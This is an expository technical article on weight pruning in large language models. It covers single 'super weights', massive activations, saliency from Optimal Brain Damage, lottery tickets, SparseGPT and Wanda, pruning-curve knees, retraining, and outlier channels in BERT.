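# Pruning tolerance and sensitivity to outlier weights in large language models

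## Weights, activations and what it means to remove one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities by multiplying and adding billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Researchers remove weights because a model with fewer of them can need less memory or computation to run, and because the damage gives evidence about what each part of the network does.

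Setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B increased its prediction error far more than setting half of the weights in its layers to zero. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues described the model, which has 6.7 billion weights, in *LLaMA* (2023). In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), Sun, Liu and colleagues removed the half of the weights that their score ranked lowest. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, rose from 5.68 to 7.26 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues removed one weight, and perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 5.67 to 1,211.

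### One token's path through a layer

Take the prompt "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is". A lookup table turns the token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later part of the network adds its output. Llama-7B has 32 layers, and each contains two blocks, an attention block and then a feed-forward block. Writing $\mathbf{h}$ for the stream and $F$ for either block, the update is

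$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h})).$$

This update does not erase what is already in $\mathbf{h}$, so whatever one layer adds to the stream persists until a later layer adds its negative, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each of the 4,096 coordinates is a channel, and the numbering is the same for all tokens, so channel 3,968 of "France" and channel 3,968 of "is" are the same coordinate of two different vectors.

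RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size before a block uses it. For a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ channels,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \frac{\mathbf{x}}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x})}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is a learned gain for each channel. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, obtained it by simplifying the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. Llama applies it to the copy of the stream that enters a block, an arrangement known as pre-norm. The stream itself stays unnormalised, so a very large number can sit in it for many layers.

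One very large activation shrinks the others in the same token, because the model divides them all by their root mean square before the next block. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found values of about 2,000 in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B, where the median size was about 0.2. Suppose, to simplify, that one of a token's 4,096 channels holds 2,000 and the rest hold 0.2. The root mean square is then about 31, so after division the large value is 64 and the others are about 0.006. Without the large value, the root mean square would be 0.2 and the others would enter the next block as 1, more than 150 times larger.

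The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its 32 heads, working in parallel, computes a query vector from the token "is", and a key vector and a value vector from "is" and every earlier token. The head scores how well the query matches each key, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. This lets information about "France" reach the position of "is", where the model has to predict "Paris". The shares add up to one even when no earlier token is useful, so some tokens always receive attention.

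The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Llama uses a form called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and which was still the most widely adopted variant of its kind in mid-2026, according to *Prox* (2026). With $\mathbf{x}$ now standing for the normalised input,

$$\mathbf{s} = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,\mathbf{x}) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}\,\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\,\mathbf{s}.$$

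The gate projection and the up-projection each expand the 4,096 channels into 11,008 intermediate units. SiLU, defined as $z/(1+e^{-z})$, leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones to almost zero, so the gate controls how much of each up-projected value gets through. The down-projection, $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, then maps the 11,008 units back to 4,096 channels, and the result goes into the residual stream. This matrix has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, or about 45 million weights in every layer. The weight that Yu and colleagues set to zero is one of them.

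After the last layer, the stream at "is" passes through one more RMSNorm and a final matrix, which produces a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Weights, activations and channels

An activation is a number that the network computes while it processes a particular input. Weights stay the same from one text to the next and activations do not, and this makes their removal two different experiments. The feed-forward output in channel $j$ for token $t$ is a sum:

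$$y_{t,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{11{,}008} W_{jk}\, s_{t,k}.$$

Setting the weight $W_{jk}$ to zero deletes one of the 11,008 terms for every token of every text. The effect depends on the unit $s_{t,k}$ that the weight multiplies, since the weight contributes almost nothing where that unit is near zero. Removing a whole intermediate unit means zeroing all 4,096 weights in its column of the down-projection.

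Setting an activation in the residual stream to zero changes the value for one token at one depth, but it erases everything the initial lookup and the layers so far have added to that channel for that token. Removing a channel does the same for all tokens. In Llama-7B, a ten-token text has about 41,000 activations at any one depth, ten in each channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues use this difference to distinguish massive activations from outlier features. A massive activation is a single number in a fixed channel of a very few tokens, while an outlier feature is a whole channel whose values are large for many tokens.

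Removing a weight does not necessarily remove the activation it feeds. When Yu and colleagues zeroed a single weight, the huge activation downstream of it shrank by 75%. The remaining quarter must come from other contributions to the same channel.

### Perplexity and multiple-choice scores

Perplexity summarises how much probability a model gave to the tokens that really came next. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

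$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A model that chose among four equally likely tokens at each step would have the same perplexity. If the last probability drops to one in a million and the others stay the same, perplexity rises to about 89.

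By this measure, the intact Llama-7B assigns the right token a geometric mean probability of about 18%, compared with about 14% after half its weights are removed and less than 0.1% after only the one weight is removed. Perplexity has no upper limit: equal probability for all 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, and confident errors can push it higher. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports a perplexity of about 52,000 for Llama 2 7B after removing the 70% of its weights smallest in magnitude.

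Most papers also report accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and here the damage is easier to miss. The model does not have to write anything. The evaluator computes how likely each option is as a continuation of the question, usually with a correction for its length, as Touvron and colleagues did for most of their tests, and counts the likeliest option as the answer. A model that knows nothing still gets some of these right. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, put the usual floor at 25–50%, depending on the number of options, and correct for it with

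$$c = \frac{a - \kappa}{a_0 - \kappa},$$

where $a$ is the accuracy after the damage, $a_0$ the accuracy before it and $\kappa$ the accuracy of guessing.

Removing the one weight lowered Llama-7B's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, from 78.7% to 59.9%. The model kept about three quarters of its raw accuracy, but only about 35% of its margin above the 50% expected from guessing. On LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage without being given options, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

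Multiple-choice questions allow guessing, and choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions that the model Qwen3-8B had answered correctly in both multiple-choice and written form, and asked them again after removing half of its weights. For 28% of them, the model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. In those cases, the correct option still ranked first among the four given, but the first token of the correct written answer had typically fallen to third or fourth place, so a model that always outputs its top-ranked token would get it wrong. In the smaller Qwen3 models, however, the ability to choose suffered at least as much as the ability to write.

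Average accuracy can also stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found this in compressed models, with some answers flipping from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Perplexity is good at detecting collapse but less good at detecting selective forgetting. It averages over all tokens, most of which are ordinary words, so losing some rarely needed facts barely changes it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which perplexity held steady while performance on knowledge-heavy tasks got worse.

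### What goes in place of the removed part

Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what changes. Zero-ablation replaces an activation with zero, while mean-ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Some researchers use other replacements, such as the activation's value on a different input, but zero and the mean matter most for outliers.

Setting an activation to zero is often not a neutral way to remove it. If the activation is normally close to 2,000, the later layers never received a zero there in training, and part of the damage may come from this unfamiliar input. Replacing the activation with its mean (mean-ablation) keeps it within the normal range. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean-ablation deletes the information that varies between inputs and preserves whatever is constant. Running both ablations can therefore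 separate an activation's role in carrying information about the text from its role in supplying a fixed quantity that the rest of the network relies on.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested two interventions on the massive activations of Llama 2 7B, which number at most four in the residual stream. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.47 to infinity, while setting each to its average over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47. Performance therefore depends on these activations keeping their typical values, but not on their varying with the input. As a control, the team zeroed an equal number of activations of ordinary size, and performance did not drop.

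For most activations, the choice between zeroing and replacing with the mean matters much less. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.99 or higher in most of the models, whose activations average close to zero, but only at 0.54 in GPT-2, whose activations often do not. The choice also makes little difference for individual weights, which are usually small and scattered around zero. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with their overall mean had almost the same effect as zeroing them. Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero, and because the mean is so close to zero, no separate mean version is in common use. One-shot pruning does this without retraining afterwards, and sparsity is the fraction of weights set to zero.

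### Which parts to remove

The remaining choice is which parts to remove, and experiments that sound alike can differ completely in this choice. Random removal measures how much a typical part contributes. The result depends on which parts are drawn, so the experiment needs repeating; Wang and Bagci used three draws for each random damage they tested. Removing the least important parts tests how much of the network is dispensable, while removing the most important parts tests how few removals are enough to break it.

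The effect of removing a given number of attention heads can vary widely depending on which ones are removed. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on it by about 41%, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

Finding the least important weights exactly would require removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss, which nobody does for billions of weights. Researchers instead rank weights by saliency, an estimate of how much the loss would rise without a given weight. The simplest saliency is the weight's size. Sun, Liu and colleagues multiply that size by the strength of the activations the weight receives, a method they call Wanda. When Wang and Bagci removed half of the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose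 by 30% with Wanda's ranking and more than a hundredfold with the ranking by size.

Size is also a poor guide to importance among the largest weights. Yu and colleagues removed the 7,000 largest weights of Llama-7B but kept the critical one, which is smaller than some of them, and perplexity rose from 5.67 to 6.08. Random trials would be unlikely to find the critical weight, since a draw of a thousand weights out of 6.7 billion has about a one in seven million chance of including it.

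## How networks survive the removal of most of their weights

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Le Cun, Denker and Solla derived a formula for a weight's saliency, the estimated increase in error from removing it, and tested it on a network with a few thousand weights. Later researchers adapted the formula to language models, where it helps identify which half of a model's weights can be removed.

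### The saliency of a single weight

Suppose a trained network has weights $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and training error $E$. If each weight changes by a small amount $\delta u_i$, the error changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to weight $i$, and $h_{ii}$ is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as weight $i$ changes. The cross term $h_{ij}$ measures how changing weight $i$ alters the effect of changing weight $j$.

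Le Cun and colleagues kept only the curvature part. They assumed that training had converged, so that the error was at a minimum and every slope was zero. They ignored the cross terms, because the full table of $h_{ij}$ for a network of 2,600 weights has about 6.5 million entries. This amounts to assuming that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion would cost alone. They also treated the error as exactly quadratic, which removes the higher-order terms. Deleting weight $k$ changes it by $-u_k$, so its saliency is

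$$s_k = \frac12\, h_{kk}\, u_k^2.$$

A weight of 1.0 with a curvature of 0.001 has a saliency of $\frac12 \times 0.001 \times 1.0^2 = 0.0005$. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of $\frac12 \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005$. Deleting the larger weight increases the error by a tenth as much, because the error is much less sensitive to changes in that weight, but pruning by size alone would remove the smaller one first.

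The team tried the formula on a network that recognised handwritten digits from US zip codes. Its 2,578 free parameters controlled about 100,000 connections, because many connections shared a parameter. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. Deleting them at random raised the error too much to plot on the same chart.

Without retraining, the measured error closely matched the prediction for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters, then rose faster than predicted. With retraining, the error on both the training and the test digits stayed almost the same until 1,500 parameters, about 60%, had been deleted.

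A chart of the 10,000 saliencies in an earlier, larger version of the network suggested that whole groups of parameters were expendable. Le Cun and colleagues therefore removed the second-to-last layer, which eliminated half of the parameters. The squared error grew tenfold on the training digits and by 50% on the test digits, but the network misclassified fewer test digits.

### Lottery tickets

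Le Cun's network was trained at full size before it lost any weights. If 40% of the parameters are enough in the end, it seems wasteful to train the rest, but researchers who trained pruned architectures from scratch usually got worse results than with the full network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the small network can succeed if it starts from the right values. Their procedure has five steps:

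1. Give the network random initial weights and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, typically the 20% smallest in size.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their values in the copy.
5. Return to step 2, holding the deleted weights at zero.

Seven rounds at 20% leave about 21% of the weights, and fifteen rounds leave less than 4%. If the sparse network then trains to at least the accuracy of the full one in no more steps, Frankle and Carbin call it a winning ticket. They found winning tickets in several image classifiers:

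| Network | Task | Weights in the full network | Highest sparsity that matched the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | Handwritten digits | 266,000 | about 96% |
| Conv-2, Conv-4, Conv-6 | Small photographs in ten classes | 1.7 to 4.3 million | about 98% |
| Resnet-18 | The same photographs | about 270,000 | about 88% |
| VGG-19 | The same photographs | 20 million | 98.5% |

The last two networks produced winning tickets only when the step size of training was lower than usual or grew gradually at the start.

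As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the pattern of surviving connections but drew new random initial weights. In Lenet, accuracy then fell below that of the full network when 21% of the weights were left. With the original initial weights, it didn't fall below that level until about 3% were left. At 21%, the network with its original initial weights also reached its lowest validation error 2.5 times faster than the one with new weights, so the pattern of connections is not enough by itself. In VGG-19, however, networks with up to 80% of their weights removed trained well from new initial weights, and the original ones mattered only at higher sparsity.

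Ordinary pruning shows that a small fraction of a network's weights can represent what it has learned. Experiments on lottery tickets show that such a sparse network can also learn it when trained without the other weights from the start. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks, but they did not test this. Finding a ticket still requires training the full network first, often 15 times or more, which is infeasible for a large language model.

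At moderate sparsity, a pretrained language model may not need the repeated rounds of the lottery procedure. In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) pruned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, both with the lottery procedure and by deleting the smallest weights once. Below 50% sparsity, the resulting networks performed about equally well after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), and their patterns of surviving weights were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 96%.

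### One-shot pruning of language models

For models with billions of weights, even one round of retraining takes a lot of compute, so most researchers prune them in one shot. Magnitude pruning, which ranks weights by size alone, works badly on many large language models. On OPT-175B, a model from Meta with 175 billion weights, it seriously damages the model when more than 10% of the weights are removed, and removing 50% raises perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000.

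Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, got much further by treating each weight matrix as a separate problem. They ran 128 passages of ordinary web text through the model and recorded the inputs $X$ that reached a matrix $W$. They then looked for a pattern of deletions $M$ and adjusted weights $\widehat{W}$ that change the matrix's output as little as possible:

$$\min_{M,\,\widehat{W}}\; \lVert WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X \rVert_2^2.$$

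This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so there are no higher-order terms to drop. The curvature matrix $H = XX^{\top}$ is the same for every row of $W$, which makes it feasible to keep the cross terms that Le Cun and colleagues ignored. When weight $m$ in a row goes, the best adjustment $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the row and the error $\varepsilon$ that remains are

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}.$$

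For example, suppose an output is the sum of two inputs, each with a weight of 1. Both inputs have an average squared size of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Deleting the first weight without adjusting the second leaves an average squared error of 1. The formula raises the second weight to 1.9, which reduces the error to 0.19. The larger weight makes up for most of the first input's lost contribution because the two inputs carry nearly the same information.

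Applying the formula exactly would require a separate matrix inversion for each row, because each row loses different weights. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the matrix from left to right, 128 columns at a time. It deletes the weights with the smallest $\varepsilon$ and adjusts only the weights further to the right to compensate, so all rows can share the same inverses. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B this way in about four hours on one graphics processor. At 50% sparsity, its perplexity was 8.21, slightly better than before pruning. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, rose from 75.6% to 78.5%, while the magnitude-pruned model scored 0.02%.

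Wanda, the method of Sun, Liu and colleagues, leaves out both the cross terms and the adjustments. It scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over all tokens in the sample text. If only this weight goes, output $i$ changes by $W_{ij}X_j$, and the squared change adds up to $S_{ij}^2$. This is Le Cun's saliency with the output of one matrix in place of the training error: the curvature is $2\lVert X_j \rVert_2^2$, and half of that times the squared weight is $S_{ij}^2$. For each output, Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring half of the weights that feed it.

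Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-7B at 50% sparsity. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests.

| Method | Adjusts the remaining weights | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | – | 5.68 | 60.0% |
| Magnitude pruning | No | 17.29 | 46.9% |
| SparseGPT | Yes | 7.22 | 54.9% |
| Wanda | No | 7.26 | 54.2% |

With half of the weights removed, SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, performs almost the same as Wanda, which leaves them unchanged. Compensation therefore cannot be the main reason why the model survives. It helps more when fewer weights remain, and at 70% sparsity it lowered the perplexity of the Wanda-pruned model from 84.5 to 29.7.

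Much of the failure of magnitude pruning comes from ranking all the weights of a matrix together, which gives the perplexity of 17.29 in the table. When Sun and colleagues ranked each weight only against others that share its input, still by size alone, perplexity was 8.86. A few inputs in large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest, and even small weights that multiply them matter. Ranking across the whole matrix can remove most of those weights, but ranking within each input always keeps half of them. Wanda's input norm protects them more directly, along with the very few weights the whole model depends on.

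### The shape of the pruning curve

As sparsity rises, the damage stays small over a wide range, then grows faster until the model collapses. OPT-13B, for example, has a perplexity of 10.13 when intact and between 10.07 and 10.09 after Wanda removes 10%, 20% or 30% of its weights. Its perplexity rises to 10.63 at 40% and 11.42 at 50%.

The knee appears in the results for Llama-7B. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it would curve upward even if the loss rose in a straight line. The table therefore also gives the increase in loss, calculated from the perplexities that Sun and colleagues measured after pruning with Wanda. The last column roughly estimates how the loss would grow if the increases from separate deletions added up.

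| Sparsity | Perplexity | Rise in loss | Rise if costs simply added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 10.66 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 84.5 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| 80% | about 5,000 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The values in the last column are calculated from the measured rise at 50%, assuming that the scores, with their signs restored, follow a bell curve around zero. Under that assumption, the lower-scoring half of the weights, which are removed first, account for only about 7% of the total damage, because the damage from removing a weight grows with the square of its score. This explains much of the flat stretch.

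Adding up the increases in loss from deleting each weight separately does not explain the knee. At 80% sparsity, the real loss has risen more than five times as much as that sum predicts. Part of the gap comes from cross terms, which the sum omits. In the example with two correlated inputs, deleting either weight alone raises the loss by 1, but deleting both raises it by 3.8, because neither weight is left to compensate for the other. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the gap between prediction and measurement in their digit network to cross terms and to higher-order terms, which grow once larger weights are removed. In a language model, the layers add to the problem. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation, which is that one-shot methods evaluate each deletion by its local effect and the resulting errors accumulate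 through the network.

Jaiswal and colleagues call the position of the knee the essential sparsity. They define it as the sparsity beyond which removing more weights takes a model's score on a task outside a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the intact model's score, and they set $\varepsilon$ to 1%. A steadily declining curve would also cross this threshold, so the definition does not establish that a knee exists. The evidence for a knee is the sharp turn in the curves they measured.

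Those curves came from BERT, three small OPT models and several image models. In all of them, about 30–50% of the weights could be removed without a significant drop in performance. The team fine-tuned most of these models on each task after pruning, which could restore some of the lost performance. The exception was Vicuna-7B, a chatbot built on Llama, which the team tested on MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects, without fine-tuning it after pruning. Its curve had a similar shape, and it turned downward at a higher sparsity with SparseGPT than with magnitude pruning.

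The team also trained BERT from scratch to see where the dispensable weights come from. The number of zero weights stayed low at first, then jumped after 22,000–25,000 of the 50,000 training steps in the runs with the most text and after about 40,000 in those with the least. Models trained on more varied text ended up with more zero weights and tolerated pruning better. This redundancy therefore seems to develop during training, at least in a small model, and is not just left over from the random initial weights.

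### How the knee moves with method, model and test

A better pruning method can remove more weights before perplexity rises sharply. *The Sparsity Whisperer*, which appeared in August 2026, compares several methods on Llama 2 7B, which has a perplexity of 5.12 in these tests before pruning. One of them, ALPS, solves the same problem as SparseGPT more accurately but requires more computation. The paper also introduces Whisper, which modifies SparseGPT in the gate and up-projections to focus on preserving the differences between a matrix's outputs for different inputs. It does this because some units distinguish between similar inputs, and pruning damages those units badly.

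| Method | Perplexity at 50% sparsity | Perplexity at 65% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 14.89 | about 37,000 |
| Wanda | 6.31 | 18.81 |
| SparseGPT | 6.09 | 10.64 |
| Whisper | 6.04 | 9.46 |
| ALPS | 5.88 | 8.24 |
| ALPS with Whisper | 5.89 | 7.94 |

At 50% sparsity, every method except magnitude pruning gives nearly the same result, but at 65% whether the model is usable depends on the method. A collapse at a given sparsity may therefore depend as much on which weights were removed as on how many the model needs.

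The same experiments cover Llama 3.1, a family of models from 2024 with up to 405 billion weights. The figures below are for SparseGPT. The benchmark score is the average of six tests, including MMLU.

| Model | Perplexity: dense, 50%, 65% | Benchmark score: dense, 50%, 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12, 6.09, 10.64 | 53.2, 48.4, 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84, 7.80, 14.51 | 61.5, 53.2, 39.0 |
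| Llama 2 70B | 3.12, 3.81, 5.22 | 65.2, 62.7, 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64, 4.94, 7.29 | 70.6, 65.8, 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.34, 2.59, 4.86 | not measured |

Llama 3.1 8B tolerates pruning less well than the older Llama 2 7B. Removing half of the weights raises perplexity by 34% in Llama 3.1 and by 19% in Llama 2, and Llama 3.1's benchmark scores also fall more. One plausible reason is that Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, which left fewer weights that contribute little. This explanation would seem to conflict with the BERT result, in which more text made a model easier to prune. But Jaiswal and colleagues varied only the amount of distinct text and kept the number of training steps the same, and the two Llama generations also differ in other ways.

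Whether larger models tolerate pruning better depends on the measure. Frantar and Alistarh concluded that they do, because 50% sparsity raised perplexity by a third in the smallest OPT model and not at all in the two largest. The benchmark scores of Llama 3.1 are consistent with this, since the 8B model loses 8.4 points at 50% sparsity and the 70B model loses 4.9. But perplexity rises more in the larger Llama models, by 34% in the 8B model, 87% in the 70B model and 93% in the 405B model. The unpruned 405B model has a perplexity of 1.34, which means it gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 75%. That is very high for text it has supposedly not seen, so it has probably memorised many of the Wikipedia articles in the test. Pruning may be destroying some of that memory while doing less damage to more general abilities.

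Qwen3, a model family that Alibaba released in 2025, was tested under a stricter rule called 2:4 sparsity. Two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, so that graphics processors can skip them. This rule also removes half of the weights, but it leaves less choice about which ones. With SparseGPT, the perplexity of Qwen3 8B rose from 6.51 to 9.04 and its benchmark score fell from 68.3 to 51.1. The 14B version's score fell from 71.7 to 57.8.

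*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models also lose less accuracy than smaller ones when pruning removes whole structures instead of single weights. At 20% pruning, average accuracy fell by 1.0 point in the 32B model and 2.4 points in the 4B model.

These newer results may slightly overstate how well pruned models perform, because *The Sparsity Whisperer* uses Wikipedia text both to choose which weights to remove and, in separate passages, to measure perplexity. When Sun and colleagues chose weights with general web text, SparseGPT left Llama 2 7B with a perplexity of 6.51 at 50% sparsity, compared with 6.09 in *The Sparsity Whisperer*.

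The knee for a given model also varies between tests. After Wanda removed half of its weights, Llama-7B kept about 81% of its margin above guessing on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, but only 57% on MMLU, which requires more factual knowledge. Jaiswal and colleagues also found that the knee depended on the task. It depended less on model size. On a small test of logical inference, the knee came at about 60% sparsity for BERT and about 40% for OPT-1.3B, which has roughly ten times as many weights.

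### Retraining and very high sparsity

The evidence that networks can survive losing well over half their weights is stronger for older, smaller networks than for language models. The 1989 digit network lost 60% of its parameters and the lottery tickets lost 88–98%, but these networks all classified small images and were retrained. One-shot pruning of Llama-7B raises perplexity by 28% at 50% sparsity and nearly doubles it at 60%.

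A pruned model can slightly outperform an intact model with a similar number of weights. Llama 2 13B with half of its weights removed by Wanda averages 60.8% on the seven tests used by Sun and colleagues, compared with 59.7% for the intact 7B model. The advantage disappears at high sparsity. At 80%, the best pruned version of the 70B model has a perplexity of 25.9, far worse than the intact 7B model's 5.12, even though it still has about twice as many weights.

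Retraining recovers much of what one-shot pruning loses. Sun and colleagues removed half the weights from Llama-7B, then trained it for up to three days on four GPUs while keeping the removed weights at zero. Its perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the unpruned model's 5.68, and its average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 58.2%.

With enough training, language models too can lose most of their weights and still predict text fairly well. Randrianantenaina and colleagues alternate between the two in a method called ETAPS. It deletes weights in 32 stages, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so that a run aiming for 90% sparsity has reached 79% halfway through the stages. Between deletions, it trains a small set of adjustments to the surviving weights. The gradients from that training, multiplied by the sizes of the weights, then determine which weights go next. The whole run uses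 about 67 million tokens of text. The team compared the results on Llama 2 7B, whose intact perplexity is 5.47 in its tests, with one-shot pruning and with full fine-tuning after one-shot pruning:

| Sparsity | Wanda | SparseGPT | Wanda, then full fine-tuning | ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77 | 28 | – | 11.0 |
| 80% | 2,226 | 119 | – | 14.2 |
| 90% | 6,477 | 1,369 | 31 | 21.0 |
| 95% | 9,558 | 5,075 | 69 | 28.6 |
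| 99% | about 124,000 | about 15,000 | 196 | 46.1 |

At 90% sparsity, fine-tuning lowers a collapsed model's perplexity from 6,477 to 31. The weights that Wanda keeps can evidently support a working language model, but only after further training. Removing weights gradually works even better, because each stage removes only as many as the remaining weights can compensate for.

The recovery is much weaker on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The intact Llama 2 7B averages 60.2% on the team's seven tests, while collapsed versions score 32–33%, roughly what guessing would give. At 90% sparsity, the ETAPS model scores 38.8%, so it keeps less than a quarter of the intact model's lead over the collapsed versions, although its perplexity is only about four times that of the intact model.

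### Choosing the weights one by one

These results all depend on choosing weights individually. When Sun and colleagues removed whole units from Llama-7B, again without retraining, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 16.4 with 10% of the units removed, to 98 with 20% and to about 900 with 30%, even under the best of four selection rules. A unit made up mostly of dispensable weights may still contain a few that the model needs, and removing the unit removes those too.

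The weights in a single down-projection matrix can differ greatly in importance. In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, using Wanda to remove half of the weights in every down-projection of Llama 2 7B, under the strict 2:4 rule, raised perplexity only from 5.12 to 5.63. The rest of the model was left unpruned. In Llama-7B, removing one particular weight from a down-projection pushes perplexity above 1,000.

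## Removing a few outlier features from the hidden state

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) set 48 individual parameters to zero in BERT-base, which has 110 million, and the model's loss almost doubled. Those parameters control two channels of the hidden state, the vector that each layer passes on for each token. BERT had a reputation for tolerating pruning. Researchers therefore knew of such abrupt failures three years before anyone reported the single critical weight in Llama-7B.

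### Two channels in BERT

BERT learns by filling in words that its trainers have hidden from a text. Unlike Llama, it normalises the stream after each block, so the last step of every layer is a LayerNorm:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's channels, and $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are a learned gain and bias for channel $i$. Setting $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ to zero makes the channel zero for every token. BERT-base has 12 layers, so removing one channel from every layer means zeroing 24 parameters.

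Kovaleva and colleagues looked for channels whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. They relaxed the rule to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT from Facebook. In BERT-base, they found channels 308 and 381. The channel numbers are arbitrary, since another published copy of the same model has its outliers in other channels.

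The table gives the loss for predicting masked words in Wikipedia articles. As a control, the team removed the same number of randomly chosen channels and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Parameters set to zero | Loss, intact | Loss, random channels | Loss, outlier channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
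| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Removing a few outlier features from RoBERTa's hidden state raised its perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the damaged model filled the masked gaps with implausible words and also garbled words that were not masked.

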